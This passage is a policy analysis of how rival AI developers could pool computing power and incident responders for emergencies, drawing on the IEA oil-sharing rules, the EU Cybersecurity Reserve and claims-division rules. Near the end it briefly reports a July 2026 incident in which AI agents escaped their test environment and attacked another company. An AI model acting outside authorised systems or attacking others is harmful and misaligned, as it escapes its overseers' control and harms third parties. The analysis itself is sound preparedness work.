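The blueprint did not settle how binding providers' commitments would be. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes supercomputers, was one of seven respondents to a public consultation. It argued that providers should not be able to opt out once their machines matched a need, and warned that the emergency might disable some of the reserve. The council itself wrote of incentives for centres to volunteer a share of their resources. The project has moved slowly since. A pilot office, whose members include the Defense and Energy departments and the National Institutes of Health, held a tabletop exercise in 2024. But NITRD, the federal programme for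 computing research that hosts the office, still describes the office's purpose as to "envision a pathway" to rapid access.

### Responders who have promised themselves twice

An obligation to supply people needs different terms. "Ten responders" might mean ten specialists in cloud systems or ten recent graduates. The agreement should state their skills, how many days they will work, how soon they can start and whether anyone else has a claim on them. Other claims are easy to overlook. Incident response firms sell retainers, which clients pay for the right to call on them, and a firm with 12 responders may have promised all 12 to each of three clients. Each contract is accurate on its own, and the firm can honour them all for years, but it will fall short if two clients need all 12 responders in the same week.

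The European Union has built a reserve of this kind, the Cybersecurity Reserve, through which private firms have agreed to provide services after serious cyberattacks. Poireault (2026), in *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*, counts 47 suppliers. Each passed a check on who controls it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the reserve, and the EU funds it from its budget, with €36 million for 2025 to 2027 according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025).

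Under the European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, a company under attack can't apply for help directly. Requests come from national cyber crisis authorities and response teams, or from the team that protects the EU's own institutions. Authorities in some associated countries may also apply. Moldova was the first of these, and the EU admitted Ukraine in June 2026. A request must describe the victim, the likely impact, the help needed and what the applicant has already done. Applicants qualify only if they are taking all appropriate measures themselves.

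When several requests arrive together, ENISA and the European Commission rank them by these criteria:

- the scale and severity of the incident;
- the type of victim, with priority for "essential" entities, a legal category;
- the possible impact on the countries or institutions affected;
- the risk that the incident will spread across borders;
- the applicant's own efforts to respond.

If two requests rank equally, one from a member state takes priority over one from an EU institution or an associated country. The law does not weight the criteria, so a severe attack confined to one country could rank above or below a milder one that is spreading. Governments may accept a public agency's judgement in such cases, but competing AI developers would probably trust it less.

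Member states and EU institutions that request help must get an answer within 48 hours. The European Court of Auditors' *Opinion 02/2023* (2023) had criticised the draft law for promising a reply "without delay" but setting no deadline. The 48-hour limit in the final law covers only the answer, so a team may arrive later. Suppliers must be able to provide the service "within a short timeframe", which would be too vague for a pool that must handle attacks that spread as fast as WannaCry.

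The law also requires suppliers to show technical competence, continuity of expertise and freedom from conflicts of interest. None of these criteria expressly forbids a firm from promising the same people to another client, though individual contracts may. Some overlap is intended. In 2026 ENISA invited bids for a contract under which three suppliers would serve nine member states, for up to €18 million over four years, or at most €500,000 a year for each state. At an assumed €1,500 a day, that would pay for about 330 days of an expert's time, or a team of eight for about 40 days. The arrangement works well if emergencies in the nine countries do not coincide.

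Outsiders can't tell how much overlap there is. ENISA said it could not reveal details of the services or their users, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*. ENISA (2026) consulted the public until September on a draft certification scheme for response firms. The draft has a section on availability and continuity, so it could eventually give buyers some independent assurance.

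AI developers could require suppliers to work only for the pool, but then they would be paying skilled people to wait. A cheaper rule would make each supplier tell the pool's administrator how many days it has promised to others, and cap the total days promised at, say, one and a half times what its staff can deliver. The EU makes waiting less wasteful by counting its reserve in expert-days and letting suppliers convert unused days into preventive work such as exercises and training. If AI developers did the same, responders could spend quiet months testing members' defences and would already know their systems when an emergency came.

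Borrowed evaluators can't start without access, so the borrower has to keep that ready too. A's own obligation should therefore include giving a stated number of outside evaluators working access within, for example, four hours.

### Where borrowed computing power goes

Even when lenders supply everything they promised for safety work, the borrower can use the loan to free its own compute for other work. In the running example, suppose A normally uses 20 of its 100 units for safety work and 80 for its products (illustrative figures). A discovers a dangerous fault, and B and C lend it 30 units for safety testing, expecting it to have 50 units on safety. A instead does all its safety work on the borrowed 30 and moves its own 20 to product work. Safety work gains only 10 units, while A's product work gains 20 because two competitors lent it compute. Inspecting the borrowed chips would not reveal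 this, because all of them are doing safety work.

Economists call a resource *fungible* when one unit can replace another. Money and computing power are highly fungible. Responders are less so, since a specialist in tracing intruders can't easily switch to building products.

The agreement has to cover all of A's computing power, not just the borrowed chips, for example by requiring A to keep its own 20 units on safety work for as long as the loan lasts. But an auditor would then need to see how A uses all its computing power, and the members would have to agree on what counts as safety work. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. A would also have a reason to under-report its safety work before any emergency, so that it had less to maintain. The members could instead require a borrower to pause its optional training and use up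 its own reserve before it claims anyone else's. This rule is easier to check, and it resembles the EU's requirement that applicants take all appropriate measures themselves.

The economic model in Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, helps to explain why this matters for safety as well as fairness. In it, several developers race to build a powerful AI system. Each buys computing power at price *r* per unit, and uses an amount *x* to improve performance and an amount *y* to improve safety. Performance *p* and safety *s* are then

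*p* = *b* · *x*ᵝ

*s* = *a* · *y*ᵅ / *p*ᶿ

The constants *a* and *b* measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable.

A developer's chance of winning the race, *q*, is its own performance divided by the sum of everyone's. Its chance of not causing a disaster is *s*/(1 + *s*), so *s* represents the odds in favour of safety. In the basic version, any developer can cause a disaster, and the chance σ that nobody does is the product of these individual chances. If there is no disaster, the winner receives a prize worth 1. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer suffers a loss *d*. A developer's expected payoff is therefore

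*u* = σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*x* + *y*)

Each developer chooses *x* and *y* to maximise its payoff, given the others' choices. No simple formula gives the outcome, so Jensen and his co-authors computed it numerically for various values of the constants.

They found that when the developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. This is because increasing both *x* and *y* by a factor of *c* multiplies a developer's safety by *c* raised to the power α − θβ. When θβ exceeds α, safety falls, because the added performance creates danger faster than the added safety work removes it.

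If α and β are 0.5 and θ is 1.5, a developer with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 9 to 1) lowers that chance to about 88 per cent by doubling its computing power for both purposes. Doubling only the part for safety raises the chance to about 93 per cent. These numbers are illustrative and ignore any reaction by competitors, but they show that the same machines can reduce or increase the danger depending on whether the borrower can divert them. The paper calls this a moral hazard arising from the dual use of compute, because whoever sets the price can't dictate how the buyer will divide what it buys.

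The model's other results are less favourable to a pool. If a government, for example, makes computing power cheap enough for one developer, a safe outcome becomes almost certain, because competitors can no longer keep up and the developer can concentrate on safety. But smaller subsidies can make a safe outcome less likely, and a loan from a pool is likely to be small because no group of rivals would agree to a very large one. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a developer usually helps if it thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its competitors do, but often reduces safety if it is only somewhat more cautious.

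The model describes a race with a steady price for computing power, but a pool would lend for a few weeks to a company trying to contain a fault. Such a company has stronger reasons than usual to spend on safety. According to the paper, researchers have much less evidence on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does, so nobody knows whether θ exceeds α/β. The model supports a condition on the borrower's total safety work, but members can't use it to decide how strict that condition should be.

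### How large the reserve should be

The right size depends mainly on whether members' emergencies tend to coincide. In this illustrative example, three equal members each have a 10 per cent chance per year of an emergency that takes 100 units to handle. The table gives the chance of each level of need in a given year, under three assumptions. In the middle column, there is a 2 per cent chance of a shock that strikes all three members, and separate risks bring each member's total to 10 per cent.

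| Units needed in the year | Independent risks | Partly shared risk | One shock hits all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9% | 75.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 24.3% | 20.2% | 0% |
| 200 | 2.7% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |

If the risks are independent, two or more members need help in only 2.8 per cent of years, so a pool of 100 units is enough in at least 97.2 per cent. Three companies that relied on themselves would need 100 units each, or 300 in total. Shortfalls should occur in fewer than 2.8 per cent of years, because two emergencies in the same year may not overlap. If each lasts a month and starts on a random date, only about one pair in six overlaps, and the pool would fall short in roughly 0.5 per cent of years.

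If every shock hits all members at once, the pool needs 300 units and pooling saves nothing. The average need is 30 units a year in all three columns, so members who plan by the average won't notice the difference between them.

The middle column, which includes a small shared risk, is probably the most realistic. A pool of 100 units falls short in 3.9 per cent of years, not much worse than the 2.8 per cent when risks are independent. But a pool of 200 falls short in 2.1 per cent of years, compared with 0.1 per cent. Members who doubled their reserve believing their risks were independent would run out about twenty times as often as they expected.

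These sums assume that the reserve survives the emergency. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's warning applies here, because if a member loses the data centre that holds its share, the other two must supply all 100 units. Each of the three must then hold 50, for a total of 150, which is still half of what they would need separately. The problem is bigger when members are unequal. In the running example, C holds 60 of the pool's 100 units, so if C loses its machines, A and B can offer it only 40. The members should therefore size the pool by what would remain if its largest contributor lost its share.

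AI developers have no long record from which to estimate how closely their risks are linked. A fire in one company's data centre has little to do with its rivals, but many developers use the same makes of chip and the same open-source software, and the incidents of 2026 came to light within a few months of one another. It would make sense to pool chips against the loss of a data centre and to be more cautious about pooling responders. The agreement could set the number of responders a member must be ready to lend, and also a minimum it must employ and may always keep at home, since that minimum is all it can count on in a shared emergency.

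## Deciding when the emergency rules take effect

In the running example, B and C keep 90 units of computing capacity and ten responders ready to lend. The three companies still need a rule for when A may call on them. The trigger could be a measured threshold, such as the loss of a fifth of A's chips, or somebody's judgement that A is in serious trouble. Either way, the companies have to agree who decides that the trigger has been met, whether anyone can block that decision, how soon it takes effect and when it lapses.

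A threshold is hard to dispute, but it will miss any emergency that its drafters didn't think to measure. Judgement can cover almost any emergency, but the people who know enough to judge A's position may work for the companies that would have to lend. The IEA governments' 1974 treaty relies on a threshold. In 1984 they added a procedure that relies on judgement, and all six of their joint actions have been closer to that procedure.

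### The 7 per cent threshold

The treaty's emergency rules apply to the whole group when it loses 7 per cent of its daily oil supply, or can reasonably expect to. They apply to a single country when it loses more than 7 per cent of its normal consumption. Members must then restrain demand and share the available oil under a fixed formula. If the group loses 12 per cent, members must restrain demand further.

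According to the IEA history, the agency's secretariat (its permanent staff) would calculate a group loss by comparing members' consumption over the most recent four quarters, which it treats as normal supply, with the supply it expects them to receive during the disruption. It would work out the expected supply by subtracting the estimated loss from a forecast made before the crisis. If it lacked detailed reports from companies and governments, it would assume that members lose the same proportion of their supply as the rest of the world.

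Suppose normal supply is 100 and the earlier forecast was 102 (illustrative figures). If the staff estimate that the world has lost 10 per cent of its oil, members can expect 91.8, a shortfall of 8.2 per cent, and the rules apply. If they estimate 8 per cent, the shortfall is 6.2 per cent and the rules don't apply. The staff rely on information from governments, diplomats and oil companies in the first confused days of a crisis. If they overstated the remaining supply by 4 per cent as a result, a real loss of 9 per cent would look like about 5.

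Once the secretariat finds that a loss has reached the threshold, the emergency measures take effect within 24 days unless the Governing Board, on which every member government sits, blocks them. Blocking them requires about three-quarters of the member countries, together holding at least 60 per cent of the votes. In 1994, when the agency had 23 members, that meant about 17 governments. Neither the United States nor the European Union countries could have blocked the measures on their own. The Board can also shorten the 24 days, and if every member agrees, the measures can start on the first day.

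Under the treaty, a government that wants to stop oil sharing has to recruit most of the others, whereas under Europe's 1972 scheme it could simply withhold its consent. The founders had seen in 1973 that governments hesitate most when a decision is most urgent, so they treated the size of the loss as a technical question and left it to international civil servants. In the 1980 talk *Role of the IEA in World Energy Supplies*, Scott described the result as a more or less automatic system in which governments had given up their vetoes. The secretariat then had about 125 staff, who answered to the agency rather than to their home governments.

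### Sweden's request

In May 1979, Sweden became the first member to ask the agency to apply the rules for a single country. Iran's oil exports had virtually stopped the previous December, during its revolution. According to Scott, the group's loss was only about half the 7 per cent threshold, but some members, including Sweden, had lost more than 7 per cent. No member had made another such request by 1994, when the agency published its history.

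The Governing Board found too little support for activating the rules and asked the secretariat to study the case further. The secretariat attributed Sweden's shortage to a severe winter, technical problems and price controls. Some of the technical problems had cut deliveries from the Soviet Union, and price controls can lead oil companies to sell elsewhere. In June the agency's executive director found several large oil companies willing to consider helping. The causes of the shortage then eased, and Sweden no longer needed the rules.

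Sweden passed the threshold, but this triggered nothing automatically. The reversed burden protects a member only after the secretariat has made a finding. Sweden evidently didn't have one, so it needed votes in favour, a requirement the founders had wanted to spare countries in trouble.

The informal solution was cheaper than sharing, and if price controls had helped cause the shortage, it also spared other countries the consequences of a Swedish policy. But it depended on the goodwill of oil companies and on the market happening to improve, and Company A would have to ask its competitors for help.

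Another problem with the 7 per cent threshold was that the founders based it on lost supply, when the damage came mainly through the price. Oil prices roughly doubled during 1979, and by the end of 1980 buyers were paying around $40 a barrel for immediate delivery, although the group never came near a 7 per cent loss.

### Narrower causes and a looser procedure

After the Swedish case, the agency narrowed the old rules and added new ones. At the Board's request, executive director Ulf Lantzke wrote to member governments on 2 June 1980 to set out which causes should count. He included producers' export cuts for political or economic reasons, and interruptions caused by war, other hostile acts or major natural disasters. He excluded normal market movements, the industry's ordinary operating difficulties, strikes, and shortages that would soon end anyway. Most of Sweden's reasons would probably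 not have counted.

A list of exclusions like this stops members from paying for one another's mismanagement. It also gives reluctant lenders something to dispute, especially the last exclusion, because nobody can be sure in the first week whether a shortage will end soon.

The new procedure dealt with disruptions below 7 per cent. From 1981 the Board had to meet promptly whenever supplies were seriously disrupted, and in July 1984 it adopted the Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures, which have no percentage threshold. Instead, the Board's chairman decides whether the world has suffered, or is about to suffer, a "significant net loss" of oil. If so, the Board must meet and consider the cause, size and likely length of the disruption, the state of the market and the stocks available. Members then discuss how much each will release from its stocks or save by cutting consumption. All members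 have promised to contribute, but the amounts are not fixed in advance.

The secretariat had argued that releasing stocks adds oil at once and can calm panic buying. But the 1984 procedure depends on a political decision, so it lacks what the IEA history calls the "fail-safe" of the treaty. Members accepted this partly because the treaty's rules remained available for the worst cases. In March 1979 they had agreed to cut their combined demand by 2 million barrels a day but set no national amounts, so no government was clearly responsible if the group fell short. They learned from this and set an amount for each country in the Gulf crisis of 1991.

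### The decision of March 2026

The largest test came after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran almost completely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 million barrels a day, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The IEA's executive director convened the member governments on 10 March. All 32 agreed the next day, 11 days after the war began, to release 400 million barrels, according to the IEA's announcement (2026).

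Much of the bargaining took place elsewhere. President Macron of France said the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, had prepared the move, according to The Indian Express' *IEA agrees to release 400 million barrels of emergency oil* (2026). Bloomberg's *IEA Proposes Massive Release of Emergency Oil Stockpiles* (2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Japan announced releases before the formal decision, and that Japan intended to go ahead whatever the others did.

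Later that month the IEA (2026) published the pledges of 30 countries, which came to 426 million barrels.

| Country | Pledge (million barrels) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | 40.4% |
| Japan | 79.8 | 18.7% |
| Canada | 23.6 | 5.5% |
| South Korea | 22.5 | 5.3% |
| Germany | 19.5 | 4.6% |
| France | 14.6 | 3.4% |
| United Kingdom | 14.0 | 3.3% |
| Türkiye | 11.7 | 2.7% |
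| Spain | 11.6 | 2.7% |
| Italy | 10.0 | 2.3% |
| 20 others, from Poland (7.5) to Luxembourg (0.1) | 46.7 | 11.0% |
| Total | 426.2 | 100% |

Canada and Mexico pledged extra production instead of stocks. Members in Asia and Oceania made their oil available immediately, while those in Europe and the Americas started at the end of March, according to an IEA (2026) update. The American share alone would take about 120 days to deliver.

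Eleven days is quick for 32 governments, but agreement was unusually easy because every member faced the same rise in prices and the largest contributor wanted the release. The speed therefore doesn't show that a pool can do without an automatic trigger. In 1979, by contrast, Sweden was asking for help from countries that were mostly in less trouble than it was. A pool of AI developers is most useful in an emergency like Sweden's, when one member is in trouble and the others have something to spare, but the others then have the least reason to vote yes.

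### Why the IEA released stocks instead of sharing oil

Neither the agency's announcements in March 2026 nor its current description of how it responds to emergencies mentions a finding under the treaty or the sharing rules. The treaty is still in force, though, in a version amended in February 2022. Governments may have discussed sharing in private, but the agency has published nothing that shows they did. It hasn't explained the choice either, so the reasons have to be inferred from the circumstances.

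The loss may not have reached 7 per cent. Figures in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *من يعيد ملء احتياطيات النفط؟* (2026) imply that the world used about 105 million barrels a day in 2025. Before the war, the IEA expected demand to grow by 0.85 million in 2026 and supply to exceed demand by 3.7 million, according to its *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). That implies a supply of about 109.6 million. Gulf producers then cut output by at least 10 million, according to the IEA's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026). A cut of 10 million would have left about 99.6 million, or about 5 per cent less than the world used in 2025, while a cut of 12 million would have taken the loss just past 7 per cent. Without the expected surplus, even a cut of 10 million would have been a loss of about 8.7 per cent.

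This is a rough estimate for the whole world, and the secretariat would have used better data on its own members. But the largest supply disruption in the oil market's history may or may not have met the threshold, depending on how one treats a surplus that was only forecast.

Members probably released stocks mainly because oil had become expensive, not because they were running out of it. A G7 official told Reuters that no country yet faced a physical shortage of crude but that prices were rising sharply, according to Daily Sabah's *IEA to reportedly propose record release of strategic oil stocks*. Sharing would have done little about the price, because it moves oil from one member to another without adding any. Members had 1.8 billion barrels of emergency stocks, which they could sell without redirecting anyone's cargoes.

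The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil* (2026) states that IEA members had agreed to President Trump's request to lower energy prices. But the IEA maintains that its emergency system is not a tool for price intervention.

Opponents of sharing could also have cited Lantzke's letter, because his list of qualifying causes included war but not a shortage that would soon end. The US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, called the disruption a "temporary" transit problem, not an energy shortage, according to ARY News' *IEA to launch largest-ever release of oil reserves* (2026). Eight months later, members were still releasing emergency stocks.

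### Ending an emergency

Under the treaty, the secretariat repeats its calculation every month. When the loss no longer meets the threshold, it makes a second finding. The measures, which started by default, then also end by default unless the Board votes to keep some or all of them.

The 2026 release had a target in barrels but no comparable test for when the emergency was over. The IEA reported that traffic through the strait recovered strongly after an interim ceasefire in June, but that fighting resumed in July. If members had stopped releasing oil when traffic recovered, they would have had to start again within weeks. In October they agreed to speed up the remaining releases and bring the total above 400 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026).

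By November the agency was forecasting a surplus of about 1.7 million barrels a day for the last quarter. Yet members planned to release another 71 million barrels by the end of February 2027, at roughly twice the pace of September and October, according to Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* (2026). One reason was that diesel was still scarce, but Al Bayan also points to pressure from the Trump administration to bring down fuel prices before the midterm elections.

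A pool agreement needs a waiting period before help ends, so that help doesn't stop at the first sign of recovery. It also needs an expiry date that only someone independent can extend, because a company that has borrowed chips will find reasons to keep them.

### False alarms and missed emergencies

A stricter trigger interrupts B's and C's work for fewer false alarms, but makes it more likely that A will go without help in a real emergency. In the earlier illustrative figures, help costs B and C 20 in total and saves A from losing 90. If *q* is the chance that a reported emergency is real, sending help costs 20 either way, and doing nothing costs 90*q* on average. Sending help is therefore better when *q* is above 20/90, or about 22 per cent, so the companies should sometimes act on a report that is probably wrong.

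That is the answer if they have to decide at once. Suppose one day of checking would show whether the emergency is real, and that A's loss grows by 10 a day, as before. If the emergency is real, waiting costs 30, with 10 for the lost day and 20 for the help. If it isn't, waiting costs nothing. The average cost of checking first is 30*q*, which is less than 20 as long as *q* is below two-thirds. Above that, the companies should send help immediately.

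Real emergencies are rare, so even a good monitor's alarms are usually false. Suppose an automatic monitor checks for emergencies once a month for ten years, never misses one, and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the checks when there is no emergency. If there is one real emergency, there will also be about six false alarms, so only about 14 per cent of the alarms will be real. If sending help costs 20 each time, responding to all seven alarms would cost 140 to prevent a loss of 90, and the companies would be better off ignoring the monitor.

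If a second check has the same error rate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, both will be wrong together only about 0.3 times in ten years. An alarm that both confirm then has a 77 per cent chance of being real, which is high enough to act on at once. But two monitors that read the same faulty data will make the same mistakes, so the second check should use a different source, such as a person with access to A's systems.

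The costs also fall on different companies. If help is free, A has an incentive to ask early, because B and C pay for the false alarms. If A must repay the 20 even after a false alarm, it gains from asking only when *q* is above 22 per cent, which is also the best threshold for the three companies together. A may also ask too late, because asking lets two competitors know that it is in trouble. Someone other than A should therefore be able to raise the alarm.

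### Two draft triggers

The trigger for a shortage of computing power can be a threshold, because a shortage is easy to measure. A safety incident has no single quantity to measure, so its trigger has to rely on judgement. The numbers in these drafts are illustrative.

| | Compute shortage | Safety incident |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A member has lost more than 20 per cent of its normal capacity, or will within 48 hours, and the loss will last at least three days | A model has acted outside the systems its developer authorised, an intruder has copied a model, or a model in public use has a dangerous fault, and the developer's own staff probably can't contain the problem within 24 hours |
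| Causes that don't count | Late chip deliveries, growing demand, planned maintenance | Failures that stay inside a sealed test |
| Who can ask | The member | The member, its embedded evaluators, another member or an outside victim |
| Who makes the finding | The pool's administrator, from metered data | Two of three on-call assessors who work for no member |
| Time limit | 4 hours, after which the request succeeds automatically | 2 hours, after which a first team of four responders starts work |
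| Who can reverse it | An arbitrator, once help has started | A second panel of assessors, once help has started |
| When it ends | After 72 hours back above 90 per cent of normal capacity, or after 30 days | 72 hours after the assessors find the problem contained, or after 14 days unless they renew it |

The time limits are there because of Sweden. If the administrator doesn't decide in time, A gets its help without having to look for votes. "Normal capacity" would be the average over the previous 90 days, so that A can't raise the figure much in the week before it asks for help.

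The drafts leave out the IEA's blocking vote because it doesn't work in a small group. Blocking a request would take three-quarters of the three companies, which rounds up to all three, so A could always save its own request by voting against the block. If a simple majority were enough, B and C could always refuse to help. An arbitrator with the power to stop the help after it has started protects B and C from a bad request without giving them a veto. If A has to repay them for false alarms, a few wasted days won't cost them much.

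A percentage threshold favours small members. A qualifies after losing just over 20 units, but C could lose 100, A's entire capacity, and get nothing. C may object, though it is also best able to cover such a loss itself.

The July 2026 incident shows why the pool needs both triggers. OpenAI had spare computing power once it stopped training, so the first trigger would not have applied. The second would have covered agents that escaped their test environment and attacked another company, and Hugging Face could have raised the alarm itself. The assessors would still have had to judge whether OpenAI's staff could contain the problem within a day, and OpenAI might well have insisted that they could.

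Some emergencies will fit neither draft. For those, the companies could adapt the IEA's 1984 procedure: any member may call a meeting within 24 hours, and the others must attend and say what they are willing to lend, even if that is nothing.

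## Dividing what is available

Under the draft triggers, the pool fills requests in the order they arrive. Suppose the pool holds 100 units and a flaw in shared software hits all three companies in one week. A asks for 40 units on Monday, B for 50 on Tuesday and C for 60 on Wednesday. (All figures for the three companies are again illustrative.) A and B get everything they asked for and C gets the last 10, although C contributed 60 of the 100. If members write no allocation rule, they will in practice have first come, first served, which gives every company a reason to ask before it knows what it needs.

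### Four rules for a shortage

Economists call this a *claims problem*, in which several parties have valid claims on something and there is too little to meet them all. Barry O'Neill formalised the problem in 1982, and Thomson (2014) surveys later work in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*. A rule must hand out exactly what is available and give each claimant no less than zero and no more than its claim. Many rules satisfy these conditions, but four are enough to show the choice members face.

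Suppose the pool's 100 units are free for 12 days, which makes 1,200 unit-days available. A claims 300 unit-days, B 600 and C 900, so the claims total 1,800 and the pool is 600 short.

Under the *proportional rule*, every company gets the same fraction of its claim, here two-thirds.

Under *constrained equal awards*, every company gets the same amount, except that none gets more than it claimed. An equal split would be 400 each, but A claimed only 300, so it gets 300, and B and C split the remaining 900, getting 450 each.

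*Constrained equal losses* cuts every company's claim by the same amount, except that no award can fall below zero. The pool is 600 short, so each company gets 200 less than it claimed.

The *Talmud rule* combines equal awards and equal losses, using half of each claim. If the pool can't cover half of the total claims, the members divide it by equal awards, and no company gets more than half its claim. If it can, every company first gets half its claim, and the members divide the rest by equal losses. Here the half-claims are 150, 300 and 450, which use 900 unit-days and leave 300 to go towards the unmet halves. An equal loss of 200 would take A below zero, so A gets nothing more. B and C each lose 225, so B receives a further 75 and C a further 225.

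| Unit-days | Claim | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 200 | 300 | 100 | 150 |
| B | 600 | 400 | 450 | 400 | 375 |
| C | 900 | 600 | 450 | 700 | 675 |
| Total | 1,800 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The logic of the Talmud rule becomes clear when the companies are compared in pairs. B and C together receive 1,050. B claims only 600 of that, so it concedes 450 to C. C claims 900, so it concedes 150 to B. Both claim the remaining 450, so they split it equally, which gives B 375 and C 675, as in the table. The same reasoning works for A and B, and for A and C. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler published the rule in 1985 to explain how the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law, divides a dead man's estate among his creditors.

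The choice of rule matters most to small companies in a deep shortage. Under equal awards, A gets its full 300 unit-days as long as the pool has at least 900, but under equal losses it gets nothing once the pool falls to 900.

The amount available can also change after the members have divided it. Suppose they have shared out 1,200 unit-days by the Talmud rule, and then a lender loses a site and only 900 remain. If they start again from the original claims, A gets 150. If they treat the awards already announced as the new claims, A gets 75. Both methods are reasonable, so A and C would have grounds to dispute which one to use. Under the other three rules, the two methods always give the same result.

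### Inflated claims and split companies

These rules take the claims as given, but a company in an emergency writes its own claim. It could exaggerate or divide itself into several members that each claim separately. The table shows C's award, in unit-days, if A and B behave honestly.

| What C does | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims 900 | 600 | 450 | 700 | 675 |
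| Doubles its claim to 1,800 | 800 | 450 | 1,200 | 750 |
| Splits into three companies that claim 300 each | 600 | 720 | 540 | 540 |

Exaggerating a claim brings the largest gain under equal losses, where C takes the whole pool. It also helps under the proportional rule. If all three companies double their claims, the proportional shares stay the same, but if only A and C do so, B, which claims honestly, drops from 400 to 240. Under the Talmud rule C gains 75, and any claim above 1,200 brings it nothing more. The members could add a similar limit to any rule by capping each claim at the size of the pool. C's inflated claim would then bring it about 686 under the proportional rule and 900 under equal losses.

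Equal awards gives C no reason to exaggerate, because any claim above 450 gets C the same share. A could still gain a little by exaggerating. If it claimed 600 instead of 300, it would receive 400, which is 100 more than it needs for the emergency. A could run its products on the surplus. The surplus would be worthless to A only if it couldn't be used outside the emergency.

Under the equal awards rule, a company can gain by splitting. C gets 720 unit-days as three companies but 450 as one. Splitting changes nothing under the proportional rule. Under equal losses, a company loses by splitting, because each new company bears a full share of the loss. Companies can gain by merging instead, and A and B would together get 600 rather than 500. Under the Talmud rule, the effect depends on the size of the shortage. C would lose by splitting if 1,200 unit-days were available, but with only 600 it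 would raise its award from 225 to 360.

AI developers often belong to larger groups, as xAI belongs to SpaceX, so the agreement needs a rule for counting claimants. It can treat all companies under common control as one claimant. An administrator can check ownership long before an emergency, but checking whether C really needs 900 unit-days may take days. This favours equal awards in the first days and the proportional rule once an independent party has verified the claims.

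### The IEA's supply right

The founders of the IEA avoided inflated claims by basing the division on records instead of requests. Under their treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), each country has a *supply right* during a group emergency:

supply right = permissible consumption − stock drawdown obligation

Permissible consumption is the country's baseline, measured over the same four quarters that the trigger uses, less the savings that the treaty requires. These are 7 per cent of the baseline, or 10 per cent once the group has lost 12 per cent of its supply. The drawdown obligation is the amount the country must take from its own stocks:

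drawdown obligation = (country's reserve obligation ÷ all members' reserve obligations) × group shortfall

The group shortfall is the members' total permissible consumption minus the oil that the group actually has.

Suppose two countries, X and Y, each normally consume 100 a day. The group's supply falls to 180, of which X receives 70 and Y receives 110. Each must save 7, so permissible consumption is 93 each, or 186 in total, which leaves a shortfall of 6. If they have equal reserve obligations, each takes 3 from its stocks and has a supply right of 90. X is 20 below its right and Y is 20 above, so Y must supply 20 to X. Both then consume 93, with 90 from current supply and 3 from stocks.

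The stock terms are equal only because the reserve obligations are equal. Those obligations depend on net imports, so suppose X imports all its oil and Y produces half of its own. X's obligation is then twice Y's, so X must draw 4 from its stocks and Y must draw 2. Their supply rights become 89 and 91, and X receives 19 of the shared oil instead of 20 because it was required to hold more in storage.

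A country's supply right depends on the reserve it promised to hold, regardless of how much it actually holds. If X has let its tanks run down, its supply right is still 89, so it has to consume less than Y and can't pass the shortage on. A country that saves more than the required 7 per cent keeps its full supply right, so it has no reason to limit its savings. The baseline stays fixed during the emergency, so no country can raise it by burning more oil.

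A different formula applies when only one country is short. It must absorb any loss up to 7 per cent of its baseline, like the excess on an insurance policy, and the other members make up the rest in proportion to their consumption. A country that normally consumes 100 and has lost 20 would receive 13.

The formulas leave less to dispute than a request would, but they need accurate figures for current supply. If Y reports 105 instead of 110, the shortfall appears to be 11 and each country's supply right falls to 87.5. Y then sends X only 17.5 and keeps 92.5, so it gains half of what it hid. Honest mistakes have the same effect. GAO found that the countries most involved in trading oil, including the United States, had the largest data discrepancies, and the IEA complained that these countries had made too little effort to resolve them during a 1983 test.

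AI developers could use both formulas. If A alone loses 40 units and must absorb losses of up to 10 per cent of its capacity, it receives 30 units. B supplies 10 of those and C supplies 20, as in the first three-company example.

The group formula needs a change because nobody can store computing time. Suppose a shared fault leaves A with 40 working units, B with 240 and C with 560, a total of 840 instead of the usual 1,000. If each company must save 10 per cent of its normal use, permissible use is 90, 270 and 540 units, which exceeds the supply by 60. The companies have no stocks to cover this shortfall, so they must interrupt more work. Sharing the 60 units in proportion to their reserve obligations reduces their rights to 84, 252 and 504 units. C therefore lends 44 units to A and 12 to B, and every company runs at 84 per cent of normal.

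An equal percentage cut is simple, and members could calculate it within minutes from metered data. But it would treat a company serving advertisements the same as one repairing a dangerous model.

### Vaccines for outbreaks

The International Coordinating Group on Vaccine Provision (ICG) allocates vaccines by present need rather than past use, because a country with no cholera cases last year may have an epidemic today. COVAX, the scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, instead set most countries' shares by population at first. According to WHO, the ICG began in 1997 after major outbreaks of meningitis in Africa. Its members are WHO, UNICEF, Médecins Sans Frontières and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. They manage emergency vaccine stockpiles for meningitis, yellow fever, cholera and Ebola, and any country with an outbreak may apply. The cholera stockpile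 should hold five million doses at all times.

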